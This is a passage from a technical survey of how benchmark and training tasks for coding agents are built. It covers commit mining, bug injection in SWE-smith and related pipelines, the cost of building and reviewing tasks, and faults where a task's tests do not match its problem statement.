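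Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 68. In 22 of these, the pull request did more than the issue described:

| Extra work in the pull request | Tasks |
|---|---|
| resolves several issues, only one of which is in the statement | 12 |
| includes patches for other issues | 6 |
| adds features that the issue does not describe | 2 |
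| fixes further bugs that the issue does not mention | 2 |

SWE-rebench excludes pull requests that link to several issues, so it would exclude the SymPy task, whose pull request lists all three. The rule would not exclude a pull request that links to one issue but also adds a feature the issue doesn't mention. A single link can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found a pull request in the data-versioning tool DVC that fixed one issue but was accidentally linked to another. A task made from it would give the solver a description of one problem and tests for a different one.

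These faults are easy to mistake for difficulty. Of the 34 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 131 agents had solved, 14 (41%) had some mismatch between the issue and the pull request, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Unsolved tasks are therefore a poor guide to what agents cannot do, although this correlation does not prove that the mismatches caused the failures.

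A pipeline that keeps a bundled change has to extend the statement or remove some of the tests. The mining methods differ in which of these they allow:

| Collection | Problem statement | Tests | Treatment of bundled changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | human issue | developers' | drops pull requests linked to several issues |
| SWE-rebench V2 | human issue and list of interfaces | developers' | labels tasks whose tests may need unrelated changes |
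| V2 extra tasks | model, from description and code change | developers' | statement may cover the whole change |
| R2E-Gym | model, from code change and failing tests | developers' or model's | accepts only small commits |
| Scale-SWE | model, from code change and failing tests | developers' or model's | statement may cover the whole change |
| OpenSWE | human issue | developers' and model's | agent selects tests that concern the issue |

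A model that writes the statement from the failing tests could extend it to cover all three problems with `nthroot_mod` in the SymPy case. But when several tests fail, Jain and colleagues allow the model to concentrate on the most informative one or on a subset. This keeps the report short and natural, but it can recreate the original fault, because the solver still has to pass the tests that the statement leaves out. Their limits on commit size make large bundles less likely but do not prevent small ones. A complete statement would be fairer, but it would combine several unrelated requests, which few users do. Statements for the extra V2 tasks may also list at most five expected behaviours.

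Removing tests leaves the user's report unchanged. OpenSWE's agent is supposed to run only the tests that concern the issue, so for SymPy it would keep the test for the missing solution and drop the others. This depends on the agent's judgement, and running the tests would catch few mistakes, because the reference fix still passes after a test is removed and the task remains valid as long as one fail-to-pass test is left. If the agent removed too many tests, the task would accept incomplete fixes. Selection is also harder if a single test function checks all three repairs, because the agent would have to rewrite the function.

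Even a pull request with a single purpose can conflict with its issue. In another example from Fu and colleagues, the user requested a check of a full commit hash (the long code identifying a commit), but the tests check for only its first seven characters. Lengthening the task statement or removing tests would not resolve this properly, because the maintainers built something different from what the user requested.

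Dobrovolskii and colleagues use solution attempts to find such conflicts. They accept only pull requests linked to a single issue, in 13 less widely used languages, and have a model attempt each task. Other models then compare the attempt with the statement, the tests and the reference fix to decide whether the solver or the task was at fault. If the task was at fault, a repair agent can add a clarification to the statement or change the tests, but it may not alter the reference fix. During a final review, people or the models drop tasks that would need a change of purpose.

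Repairing tasks saves many that filtering alone would discard. The final benchmark has 202 tasks, and only 68 of them would have passed the original V2 procedure. Repairs took an average of 4.2 rounds per task, so the method suits a small benchmark better than a collection of 100,000 tasks.

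## Making tasks by breaking working code

Bug injection makes a task by breaking working code, as in the earlier example of deleting the leap-year rule from the date library. The original code becomes the reference fix.

When a task is made by breaking working code, the fix and the tests exist before the bug, whereas in commit mining the bug comes first. The pipeline uses the tests first to check whether an edit broke anything and later to grade the repair.

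These tests come with the repository, so the agent can read and run them unless the pipeline deletes them. Yang and colleagues left them in place in SWE-smith, which is partly why they consider its tasks suitable for training but not as a benchmark.

### Five ways to break a date library

SWE-smith has five methods for breaking working code. Suppose the current version of the date library contains the leap-year rule and the three tests from the earlier table, for "2024-02-29", "2024-03-15" and "2024-13-01".

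The most direct method is to give a language model one function and ask it to add a logical error that will break existing tests. The prompt suggests three kinds of mistake, drawn at random from a list of nine, which includes off-by-one errors and mishandled edge cases. It forbids syntax errors. It also forbids comments that point to the bug, which models otherwise tend to add. In `parse_date`, the model might change "day ≤ length of the month" to "day < length of the month". The function would then reject the last day of every month, and the test for 29 February would fail.

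Another method deletes the body of a function, keeps its name, parameters and description, and asks a model to write the body again, without mentioning bugs. The new version might accept a thirteenth month, which the test for "2024-13-01" would catch. Or it might treat every fourth year as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900. None of the three tests uses 1900, so they would all pass and the pipeline would discard this candidate.

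Mechanical edits need no language model. A program converts the function into a syntax tree, in which every condition, loop and assignment is a separate node. It then applies one of 13 edits, such as removing a condition, swapping the two branches of an if/else or changing a number by one. Removing the condition that checks for leap years would make the test for 29 February fail.

SWE-smith can also undo a past pull request, which brings back a mistake that a programmer really made. A model receives the old code change and the current version of each affected file, and rewrites the files to remove the change. Applying the old change backwards usually fails, because later edits have moved or altered the surrounding lines. If the pull request added a leap-year rule, for example, the model can find the rule wherever it now is and take it out.

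Finally, the pipeline combines two or more bugs from the same file or the same part of the project, all of which have already broken tests. For example, it might combine the missing leap-year rule with a bug in a `format_date` function.

Yang and colleagues report these results for 128 Python repositories:

| Method | Candidates | Yield | Median lines edited | Median fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
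| Ask for a bug | 31,950 | 56.0% | 3 | 4 |
| Rewrite from the description | 11,908 | 35.0% | 24 | 4 |
| Mechanical edit | 38,866 | 40.2% | 5 | 7 |
| Undo a pull request | 6,934 | 33.8% | 14 | 3 |
| Combine bugs | 10,416 | 96.9% | 11 | 15 |

### Why the yields differ

The 96.9% yield for combined bugs is not comparable with the other yields, because every bug in a combination had already broken at least one test. With the other methods, a candidate is rejected either because the edit didn't introduce a bug or because no test detected it.

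Asking a model to insert a bug produces a usable task more often than asking it to rewrite the code, because rewrites are meant to be correct and often are. The yield of rewriting should therefore fall as models improve.

How often a mechanical edit breaks a test depends on the type of edit. Swapping the branches of an if/else broke a test in 49.4% of cases, and removing assignments did so in 48.6%. Swapping the two sides of an operation broke a test in only 22.6%, since a + b equals b + a. Reordering the methods of a class did so in just 1.9%, because their order rarely matters in Python.

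Undoing pull requests has the lowest yield, perhaps mainly because some pull requests never had a fail-to-pass test. Yang and colleagues tried the method on 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django, a web framework, all of which were known to have such a test. The model recreated 92 of them, and in 84 of those, exactly the same tests failed as in the original task. The method also accepts changes that SWE-bench would exclude for lacking a linked issue, and only about 30% of the tasks it produced have one.

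The methods also explain the numbers of edited lines. A model asked to cause a failure can do so with a tiny edit. In spot checks, most of the requested bugs were simple variable assignment mistakes, such as swapping the values of `a` and `b`, despite the varied suggestions in the prompt. A rewrite changes most of a function, including lines where the new code is different but equally correct. The medians are only a rough guide, since another count in the same paper gives 19 lines for combined bugs and 20 for undone pull requests.

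Injection can break parts of a project that its past bugs never affected. For Flask, another web framework, SWE-bench has 11 tasks, which together break 15 of 207 tests (7%). Yang and colleagues asked a model for bugs in the same project and obtained 267 tasks, which break 422 of 474 tests (89%). Maintainers add most tests along with working code and rarely accept a change that makes one fail, so a project's history contains few commits at which such a test fails.

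### Writing a report for an invented bug

In SWE-smith, the language model that writes the issue receives the edit that caused the bug, the code of one failing test, the test output, and a real issue from SWE-bench Verified. The model has to copy the real issue's style, including any poor structure or small talk. It should show how to reproduce the bug, preferably with a short script, but it must not explain the cause or name the failing test.

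Yang and colleagues also tried three other kinds of text. Fixed templates give facts such as which file contains the bug. A failing test with its output describes the symptom exactly but also shows the solver how the task is graded. The original issue is the most authentic text, but only some of the undone pull requests have one.

Combined bugs are harder to describe. The model sees the code of only one failing test, although the task contains at least two separate bugs. The test output may reveal the others, but no step checks that the issue mentions them. If the issue describes only the missing leap-year rule, an agent that restores the rule will still fail because of the bug in `format_date`. The SymPy task had the same fault, since its tests covered three issues while its statement described one.

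### Choosing which code to break

Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Synth*, published at about the same time as SWE-smith, also have a model rewrite code from its description. They address a different weakness, which is that a bug in a rarely used corner of a program may be trivial or irrelevant. Their pipeline first records which tests run which parts of the code. It can then choose a function or class c with probability

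P(c) = d(c) / Σ d(cᵢ)

where d(c) is the number of tests that run c, and the sum covers all the functions and classes. If 30 tests run `parse_date`, 10 run `format_date` and none runs a function for Roman numerals, the probabilities are 75%, 25% and 0%. The assumption is that heavily tested code is central to the program. This rule chose the target for 41% of the final tasks, and uniform random selection chose the rest.

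The pipeline made 21,804 rewrites of code from seven repositories, and 9,459 (43%) passed the filters. Two examples come from pydantic, a data validation library, where the model rewrote a class that encodes and decodes text. One version did not handle invalid input. The other called `b64encode` instead of `encodebytes`, which has a similar purpose but slightly different output. Programmers make both kinds of mistake, and fixing them can take edits in several places, which is seldom true of a bug made by a single mechanical edit.

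When a bug is made by rewriting a function, the reference fix reverses the rewrite. It therefore restores the whole original function even if only one line of the new version is wrong, which no programmer would do. Pham and colleagues instead had an agent attempt the repairs and used its successful changes as reference fixes for training. These changed 5.7 lines on average, far fewer than SWE-smith's median of 24 for rewritten functions. But the two figures come from different collections, and the agent repaired only 1,661 of the 9,459 bugs, probably the easier ones.

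### Keeping accidental regressions

Many real bugs are regressions, in which a change made for another purpose breaks something that used to work. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White et al., 2025) imitates this process in the SWE-smith repositories. It asks an agent to invent a feature and add it without breaking existing behaviour. If a test fails afterwards, the result becomes a task, and a model writes the bug report from the test output. If no test fails, the agent keeps changing the code.

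An agent adding support for dates with the day before the month to the date library might swap the two numbers whenever the month is greater than 12. The text "2024-13-01" would then become 13 January instead of raising an error, and an existing test would fail. This bug is unintended, and the failing test contains no reference to the feature that caused it.

The edits that introduce bugs in these tasks are much larger than those in SWE-smith. They touch 4.2 files on average, against 1.2 for SWE-smith, and add a net 416 lines. Much of this is the new feature, so the size of the edit is a poor guide to the size of the repair. The original code is also an odd reference fix, because restoring it removes the bug but also the new feature, which a user would want to keep. The existing tests would still pass, because they passed before the feature was added.

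Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort the bugs by type and found that the accidental ones were spread more evenly across types than those of SWE-smith, which were mostly errors in logic and conditions. They also asked the same agent to introduce bugs deliberately. Most of these bugs involved tracking a program's state incorrectly or sharing data between two parts of the program by mistake. But they had prompted the agent to concentrate on such problems and given it several examples, so the comparison may understate the range of bugs that deliberate injection can produce.

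The method also depends on agents making mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent may add features without breaking anything, and suggest creating the bugs with the weaker model that is being trained.

### Aiming at an agent's own failures

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) bases its bugs on what the agent in training finds difficult, which none of the pipelines above does. It starts from that agent's trajectories, both successful and failed. A language model looks for recurring patterns in them and writes each one up as a "skill", a short document describing when the pattern applies and what to do. The same agent then takes a repository and a skill and introduces one small bug of the kind it has had trouble repairing.

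In one published example, based on the login protocol library OAuthLib, the agent tended to confuse values that have the same type but different meanings, such as a timestamp and a random code, which are both text. The resulting guide suggests bugs that mix up such values, for instance by swapping two web addresses when the program stores them. It tells the agent to use existing tests rather than write new ones.

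The pipeline checks that each task is well formed, refers to code that exists, gives the same result in repeated runs and has a valid repair. It then estimates whether the task would be useful. Training on a task shifts the model's parameters in some direction g. Let G be the direction that would improve results on 100 trusted tasks kept aside for this purpose. The reward for creating the task is

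R = V · cos(g, G)

where V is 1 for a valid task and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if training on the task would work against the goal. The reward teaches the model to create bugs that help with the trusted tasks, whether or not they are especially hard.

The pipeline produced 36,000 tasks in three rounds, each guided by the agent's newest trajectories. Xiao and colleagues point out two limits. With a fixed set of repositories, later rounds reveal fewer new weaknesses and the tasks become repetitive. The trusted tasks also determine what counts as useful, so an unrepresentative set would misdirect the whole process.

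### Training a model on reversed fixes

A general language model given the same request many times tends to produce the same few bugs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *SWE-at-Scale* by training a model to introduce bugs. They reversed 13,407 real fixes from 688 repositories, so that each training example pairs a correct file with the edit that restores the bug. A model with 9 billion parameters learned to produce the edit from the file. It can then generate such edits for any other file, and the existing tests show whether an edit broke anything.

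In a variant called SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words, and another model carries it out. The description reads like an ordinary programming request and doesn't reveal that the change will introduce a bug. This keeps the second model from producing the kinds of bugs it usually invents.

Chen and colleagues report usability rates of 72.6% for the direct version and 94.0% for SWE-at-Scale+. A target counts as usable if at least one of up to five attempts breaks a test without making a trivial change such as replacing code with `return None`. SWE-smith's yields are per candidate, so they are not comparable with these rates. Under the same five-attempt rule, SWE-smith's rewriting method reached 72.2% with its best model, so the direct version has no real advantage in usability. BugPilot's method did much worse, because adding a feature may not break anything.

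The direct version produces more diverse bugs. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples from the trained model for each of 50 files. About 47% of the samples were usable, and 88.27% of those were unique. When they asked a general model for bugs, as SWE-smith does, 44.1% of the samples were usable and only 61.74% of those were unique. The trained model therefore produced about 84 different usable bugs per file, compared with about 54 for the general one.

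Two unique edits can still be the same kind of mistake, so Chen and colleagues also measured the variety of bug types in each file by its entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the file's usable bugs that belong to type k. A file with two equally common types scores 1 bit, and one with four scores 2 bits. The trained model averaged 2.06 bits and the general model 1.22, which correspond to about 4.2 and 2.3 equally common types.

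The trained model scored only 0.58 bits with five samples per file, but part of the later increase is automatic because the number of usable samples limits the score. If only two of the five samples are usable, for example, the score cannot exceed 1 bit. The comparison at 200 samples avoids this problem, but it may put the general model at a disadvantage. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues restricted the general model to the functions and classes that a real fix had changed, while their own model could edit anywhere in the file. If they kept this restriction for the 200 samples, some of the general model's repetition would come from having less code in which to introduce new bugs.

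A separate experiment supports the idea that variety comes from the training examples. Chen and colleagues trained several models on 2,000 fixes each, varying only the number of repositories the fixes came from. Raising that number from 5 to 100 increased the variety of bugs per file.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and the samples were most varied at a moderate temperature of 0.6. At 1.0, they were less varied and only 23.4% were usable, compared with 69.0% at 0. The usability test used a temperature of 0 for the first attempt and 1.0 for the other four, so moderate temperatures might have given higher rates.

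### Moving real issues between repositories

SWE-at-Scale learns from real fixes but discards the reports that came with them. *SWE-Mirror* (Wang, Zan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the content of a real issue and recreates the problem in a different repository that is already installed, so it can use issues from projects that nobody has managed to run. The method relies on the observation that programs with similar functions often have similar bugs.

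Suppose users of a scheduling program reported that it puts 30 December 2024 in the last week of 2024, although by the international standard that day belongs to the first week of 2025. The date library also calculates week numbers, and does so correctly. SWE-Mirror would move the problem there in four steps:

1. A language model summarises the issue without reference to the scheduling program's code.
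2. An agent writes a new test for the date library, which checks the week number of 30 December 2024 and passes on the current code.
3. Another agent changes the library so that the new test fails.
4. A model writes a problem statement from the original issue, the new test and the reference fix.

The pipeline then runs the whole test suite on the broken code, again with the new test added, and once more with the original code restored. It rejects the task if the results are unstable or if restoring the code makes another test fail.

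Wang and colleagues measured the yield on 100 suitable issues in each of four languages, all picked by hand. The pipeline produced a valid task for 68% of the issues in Python, 52% in JavaScript, 36% in Go and 28% in Rust, or 46% overall. Many failures in Go and Rust were edits that prevented the program from compiling. In normal use, the yield is probably lower, because a language model selects the issues and makes some mistakes.

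The problem in a valid task may still differ from the one in the issue. Three people compared each of the 184 successful tasks with its original issue. They reached a majority verdict on 177 and judged 156 of these (88.1%) highly or moderately consistent with the issue, so 39% of the 400 issues produced a faithful task. The full collection has 60,671 tasks in only 40 repositories, and more than three quarters of them are in Python.

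### Real bugs that no test covers

Suppose the date library once accepted "1900-02-29", and a maintainer corrected the rule for century years without adding a test. SWE-smith can easily undo the fix and restore a real bug, but all the existing tests still pass, so the pipeline discards the candidate. SWE-Synth, BugPilot and SWE-at-Scale would discard it for the same reason, and so would Socratic-SWE under its published guide. SWE-at-Scale could still use the fix as a training example, since such examples don't need tests.

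The quality of a project's tests therefore affects how many tasks it can supply. Yang and colleagues found that repositories whose tests covered less of the code generally had lower yields. Ten of the 128 repositories had yields below 25%, and 27 had yields above 75%. Good coverage doesn't guarantee a high yield, because a test can run a line of code without checking its result.

This requirement also affects which bugs become tasks. When users report a bug, the tests that existed at the time have usually missed it. An injected bug becomes a task only if the existing tests catch it, so a maintainer who ran those tests before a release would have found it. Undone pull requests are a partial exception, since the test that catches the bug may have been added with the fix.

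SWE-Mirror avoids the requirement by writing a test first. If another project had an issue about century years, SWE-Mirror's agent could write a test that "1900-02-29" raises an error. The test has to pass on the working code, which rules out a test that wrongly expects a valid date. Another agent could then remove the century rule from the code. Other injection pipelines could add the same step, much as R2E-Gym and Scale-SWE write tests for past changes that have none.

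The grade would then depend on a test that a model wrote, which might check only one symptom. A solver could pass a test for 1900 by special-casing that year, and the library would still accept 29 February 2100.

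## How much money and labour the pipelines save

Reported costs range from less than 3 cents to about $20 per task, partly because actual costs differ and partly because the developers counted different expenses.

### Candidates, retained tasks and valid tasks

The cost per candidate is the total spending divided by the number of tasks the pipeline tried to make. The cost per retained task divides the same spending by the number that passed the pipeline's own checks. The cost per valid task divides it by the number that also have a fair problem statement and tests that grade correctly. These costs are related by

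cost per valid task = cost per candidate / (yield × share valid)

where the yield is the share of candidates that the pipeline retains, and the share valid is the share of retained tasks that are valid.

Yang and colleagues report what SWE-smith paid in model calls for each candidate bug. Dividing by the yield gives the cost per retained task:

| Method | Cost per candidate | Yield | Cost per retained task |
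|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a bug | 0.38¢ | 56.0% | 0.7¢ |
| Rewrite from the description | 3.93¢ | 35.0% | 11.2¢ |
| Undo a pull request | 5.53¢ | 33.8% | 16.4¢ |

Undoing a pull request costs the most per candidate, at 16.4 cents, because the model has to rewrite whole files. Because the yield is low, each valid task costs three times that. If 80% of the candidates were valid (an assumed figure), each valid task would cost 16.4 / 0.8 = 20.5 cents. Mechanical edits and combinations of existing bugs need no model calls at this stage, so the only expense is computing time.

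### SWE-smith at 2.7 cents per task

SWE-smith cost $1,360 in model calls: $1,000 to generate bugs, $160 to install repositories and $200 to write issue texts. That is 1.36 cents for each of 100,074 candidate tasks, or 2.7 cents for each of the 50,137 that broke a test and were kept. One author spent about 20 hours on the work, or 1.4 seconds per retained task.

Yang and colleagues wrote issue texts for only about 10,000 tasks, so the total cost would be higher if every task had one. At their average of 2.54 cents per text, covering all the tasks would bring the total to about $2,430, or 4.9 cents per task. These totals also exclude the cost of the machines that ran the tests. Each test run had a limit of two minutes, so checking all the candidates once took at most about 3,300 machine-hours.

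Installation took about 17 of the 20 hours of labour. For each of the 128 repositories, reviewing the setup agent's commands took about seven minutes and reviewing the log parser about one. The parser was quick to review because many Python projects use the same testing tool and can share one. Some repositories took only 3 minutes to review and others 20, and the author gave up on another 17.

This labour grows with the number of repositories, not tasks. The data analysis library pandas, for example, supplied 2,277 tasks after one installation. The 20 hours probably don't include designing the pipeline or writing its software, since installation accounts for most of them.

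Yang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on Flask. Its 11 SWE-bench tasks took an estimated 38 hours of human work, or about three and a half hours each. SWE-smith produced 267 tasks with 10 minutes of human work, 37 minutes of machine time and $2.47 in model calls. Their figure of 10.6 seconds per task includes the machine time, and the human work alone comes to 2.2 seconds.

The 11 tasks, however, have real bug reports and hidden tests, while the 267 have invented bugs and visible tests. Undoing real pull requests would give a closer match. Yang and colleagues estimate that they could recreate all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks this way for about $126 in model calls and a tenth of the human hours, but they have tried it on only 100.

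### SWE-rebench V2 and OpenSWE

Commit mining has a much lower yield, so computing time matters more. For SWE-rebench V2, the setup agent cost about 8.7 cents per repository, or $1,900 for all 21,692. Only 4,006 of the repositories supplied tasks, so each successful one cost 47 cents. The setup agent's cost averaged 5.9 cents for each of the 32,079 final tasks.

Badertdinov and colleagues also built a container image for each of 583,809 candidates. The builds took 2.71 minutes on average and 26,400 job-hours in total. Only 5.5% of the candidates became final tasks, so there were 49 minutes of building per final task. At an assumed price of 10 cents per job-hour, the builds would have cost $2,640, which is more than the setup agent cost. Neither amount includes the cost of running the tests or the three language models that judged whether each issue was clear.

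OpenSWE was far more expensive. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 to build 45,320 tasks, or about $20 each. They started with 572,114 pull requests, so they spent $1.56 per candidate and turned 7.9% of the candidates into tasks.

The difference is probably mainly because OpenSWE runs its agents on every pull request, which took 26 times as many runs as SWE-rebench V2, which runs its agent once per repository. Each run also cost about 18 times as much, partly because OpenSWE's agents write tests and grading scripts as well as installing the code, and revise all of these when a check fails. The real gap is smaller, though, because the $891,000 covers the whole construction and the $1,900 covers only setup.

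Most of OpenSWE's budget probably went on model calls, and only a small part on renting machines. Fu and colleagues used 64 machines for about two weeks, or some 21,500 machine-hours, which would cost about $108,000 even at $5 an hour.

### Why agents use so many tokens

Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. An agent uses many tokens because the model must process everything that has happened so far for each new command. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, estimated the cost of 100 attempts at SWE-smith tasks. After adjustment to a limit of 32,000 tokens of history, an average attempt made 35 model calls and processed about 749,000 tokens of repeated history, but produced only 7,700 tokens of new text. Providers charge less for repeated history, but it still accounted for more than half the cost of these attempts.

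The price of bug injection depends partly on how many model calls each bug needs. BugPilot's agent has to program a whole feature, which takes a long series of calls, while SWE-at-Scale needs only one call per candidate. Chen and colleagues limited each training example, file and edit together, to 64,000 tokens. Even five attempts at that length would use 320,000 tokens, less than half of what an average solving attempt uses. They also had to train the model first, but it was small enough to train on a single graphics processor.

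### Storage

SWE-smith's 50,137 tasks share container images and need about 295 GB, or 6 MB per task. SWE-rebench V2 has fewer tasks but needs 26.36 TiB, because its tasks start from different commits and each has its own image. That is 0.84 GiB per task, about 150 times as much as SWE-smith. SWE-Gym needed about 2.5 GB per task.

Yang and colleagues estimate that 50,000 tasks with separate images would take 50 to 150 TB. At SWE-rebench V2's average per task, the same number would take about 45 TB, slightly below their range. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, SWE-smith's images would cost $6 a month and SWE-rebench V2's about $580. The larger collection is affordable to store, but training also requires copying images to many machines.

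### Attempts and training

Making a task is often cheaper than using it. To produce training data, Yang and colleagues ran 17,906 attempts at SWE-smith tasks with a limit of $2 each, so the attempts cost at most about $35,800. Shen and colleagues' estimates imply an average of 41 cents per attempt, or $7,400 in total, which is more than five times the $1,360 spent on making the tasks.

Only 36% of the attempts succeeded, and Yang and colleagues kept 5,016 trajectories for training. Each trajectory they kept therefore cost about $1.47. Fine-tuning a model on them cost only $280, or about 5.6 cents per trajectory.

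Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to make new attempts throughout training. Shen and colleagues put the cost of two such runs at $9,202 (SkyRL-Agent) and $18,360 (DeepSWE), assuming $2 an hour for each GPU. These amounts are about 7 and 14 times the cost of making SWE-smith.

OpenSWE is an exception, because solving attempts and selection cost $576,000, less than the $891,000 spent on construction. Fu and colleagues used only trajectories from tasks that a model had solved in one or two of four attempts, which left about 9,000 tasks. With both amounts included, each of these tasks cost about $163, eight times the $20 construction cost per task in the full set. The other 36,000 tasks can still be used for other purposes, such as training a stronger model.

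### Does automation remove the labour?

Automation has removed most of the work of installing repositories. SWE-smith needed eight minutes per repository, and SWE-rebench V2 installed thousands without any manual work, partly by discarding more than 80% of the repositories it tried. Discarding that many is acceptable if any repository will do, but someone who needs tasks from a particular project may still have to install it by hand.

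Automation has also made problem statements very cheap to write, but tests still take work. SWE-smith and SWE-rebench V2 rely on tests that maintainers wrote for their own purposes, and neither budget includes that work. OpenSWE and Scale-SWE can use a model to write missing tests, but someone then has to check whether those tests are fair.

The least convincing assumption is that nobody needs to check or repair the finished tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision of a benchmark of 731 tasks, all with problem statements written by people. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together two thirds of the benchmark. Twenty-three software engineers spent a total of 404 hours on the work, an average of 33 minutes for each of the 731 tasks.

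One language model compared each problem statement with the tests and the reference fix. Another read failed attempts from four agent setups and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. The models flagged 200 tasks, and engineers then reviewed every flag. If a statement lacked something that the tests required, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then tried to solve the task from the revised statement. The team accepted the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

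The models' verdicts still needed human review, because the engineers concluded that the reported fault did not exist in 45 of the flagged tasks. But the models saved the engineers from reviewing the 531 unflagged tasks in detail.

The 404 hours may be an underestimate, because Dan and colleagues link them to the 200 flagged tasks and made many other repairs before and after that review. If the hours cover only the flagged tasks, the engineers spent about two hours on each. Some of the other repairs were probably quick. In 223 cases, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as fixing a command that ran the whole project's tests instead of the relevant ones.

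At 33 minutes per task, reviewing all of SWE-smith would take about 27,700 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person. Developers are unlikely to do this for training data, where some faulty tasks may be acceptable. Reviewing a few hundred tasks is feasible, but at an assumed $100 an hour, each review would cost $55, about 2,000 times SWE-smith's cost of generating a task.

Maintaining the tasks takes further work. Container images preserve most of a project's software, but Badertdinov and colleagues warn that outside packages and websites can change or disappear, so they plan to rebuild their environments periodically. Images may also fail on other machines. When Fu and colleagues ran the original SWE-rebench collection on their own machines, they had to drop about 2,500 of 21,300 tasks because some environments could no longer run the reference fix.

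Automation has removed much of the repetitive work of making tasks, but checking them still takes judgement. Total labour could rise, because there are now many more tasks to check.

### Training without tests

SERA avoids the need for tests by comparing two attempts at the same change. Shen and colleagues first give a model a function from a repository and a vague instruction, for example telling it that the function is related to a certain type of bug. The function usually works, so the model may tidy the code or improve its documentation instead. The model then writes a pull request description of what it did. In a new attempt, it sees only this description and tries to make the same change.

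The check is the share of the first attempt's changed lines that reappear in the second,

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

where P₁ and P₂ are the sets of lines changed in the two attempts. If the first attempt changed four lines of `parse_date` and the second reproduced three of them, r would be 0.75. A high score means that the model could repeat the change from its description. It doesn't mean that the change was correct, and a correct solution written differently would get a low score.

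For training, this seems to matter little. With up to 7,400 examples, models trained on trajectories with r = 1 did about as well as models trained on trajectories with no minimum score. But Shen and colleagues evaluated each setting only three times, with different random seeds, and the difference was close to statistical significance (p = 0.066). They could have missed a modest benefit from stricter checking.

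SERA is cheaper than SWE-smith, but how much cheaper depends on the comparison. Shen and colleagues estimate that a trajectory costs 9.2 cents with SERA and 52.3 cents with SWE-smith, including training, a factor of 5.7. Most of the saving comes from using a cheaper model, GLM-4.5-Air, instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This reduces the price of the solving attempt from 41 cents to 3.6, whereas writing the issue accounts for only 5.4 cents of the SWE-smith estimate. SWE-smith could use the cheaper model too. The SERA estimate also appears to include only one attempt per trajectory, although SERA has to make a first attempt before it can make a second.

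Shen and colleagues also report that SERA is 57 times cheaper at equal performance. According to their fitted curve, $60 of SERA data would match the 32.6% that a SWE-smith model achieved on SWE-bench Verified with $3,395 of data. Their smallest run cost $75, so the $60 is an extrapolation. The two models also started from different versions of Qwen, a family of open models. In their comparison using the same starting model, the same teacher and 4,776 examples for each method, SERA reached 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. This shows a real advantage for SERA but gives little support to a factor of 57.

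Their cost projections for better performance are even less certain. They give both $15,000 and $47,000 as the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2, a stronger open model, with GLM-4.5-Air running on rented processors.

SERA still has some environment costs, since its main experiments used 121 of SWE-smith's repositories in their existing containers. It does not need a working set of tests, which makes it useful for private projects with poor test coverage. But it produces trajectories for a model to imitate, not executable tasks. The trajectories have no hidden tests, so they cannot be used to check whether another agent has solved a problem.

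### Simulated execution

*SWE-World* goes further and replaces the container with language models. The agent still reads and edits real files, but when it runs a program, a model predicts the output. When the agent submits its work, another model predicts the test results and marks the fix as passed or failed. Both models have access to the reference fix, which the agent does not.

A pipeline that doesn't build repositories can use ones that nobody has managed to install. *SWE-World* collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories without building any of them.

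The predictions are often wrong, though. The larger model judged 77.0% of submissions correctly, and 22% of the fixes it accepted failed the real tests. Wrong predictions during an attempt also affect the agent's results. One agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real program output and 60.2% with simulated output.

The simulated data still worked well for fine-tuning. A model trained on 5,700 trajectories from the simulation solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.4% for one trained on the same number from real containers. The difference is too small to favour the simulation, but the similar scores suggest that errors in the simulated output did little harm to the training data.

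It is unclear how much money this saves. The simulation needs servers for two models with 32 or 72 billion parameters each, which may cost more than running ordinary tests. Training the models also required real containers from earlier collections. Simulation therefore makes the most sense for projects that are very hard to install or for teams that already have spare graphics processors.

SWE-MiniSandbox executes code for real, without containers. This kind of approach can reduce storage and start-up time without the errors of a simulation. It still requires finding the right packages, because the project has to run.

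### What a small safety team would pay

Suppose a team wants 200 tasks for an experiment and plans five attempts at each. It could reuse released tasks, undo pull requests in ten repositories with SWE-smith, or build tasks at OpenSWE's average cost. The table's assumptions are 41 cents per attempt, a 33-minute review of each task and $100 an hour for an engineer.

| Expense | Reuse a released dataset | Build with SWE-smith | Build at OpenSWE's cost |
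|---|---|---|---|
| Making 200 tasks | $0 | $180 | $3,900 |
| 1,000 attempts | $410 | $410 | $410 |
| Reviewing 200 tasks (110 hours) | $11,050 | $11,050 | $11,050 |
| Total | $11,460 | $11,640 | $15,360 |

The $180 covers about $45 in model calls and 80 minutes of installation work. It leaves out computing time and the time needed to learn and adapt the software. Learning and adapting it would add $4,000 if it took an engineer a week. Attempts could also cost far more with an expensive model or longer tasks. At $2 each, they would cost $2,000 in total.

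Review is the largest expense in every column. A team could reduce it by having language models select suspicious tasks, as Dan and colleagues did, or by checking only the tasks that affect its conclusions. A team that reuses a dataset still needs to review it unless someone else already has. It should also run every reference fix on its own machines, given Fu and colleagues' experience with SWE-rebench.

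At SWE-smith's prices, a full-sized collection would cost about $2,430 to build, plus computing time. At OpenSWE's prices, it would cost $891,000. Several large collections are already free to download, so a small team has little reason to build another unless it needs something those collections lack, such as private code or hidden tests.

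## Whether the tests grade correctly

A task is valid if its tests neither pass wrong fixes (false accepts) nor fail correct ones (false rejects). SWE-bench's acceptance rule cannot show that either error is rare, because it runs the tests on only two versions of the code, with and without the reference fix.

### Where the errors come from

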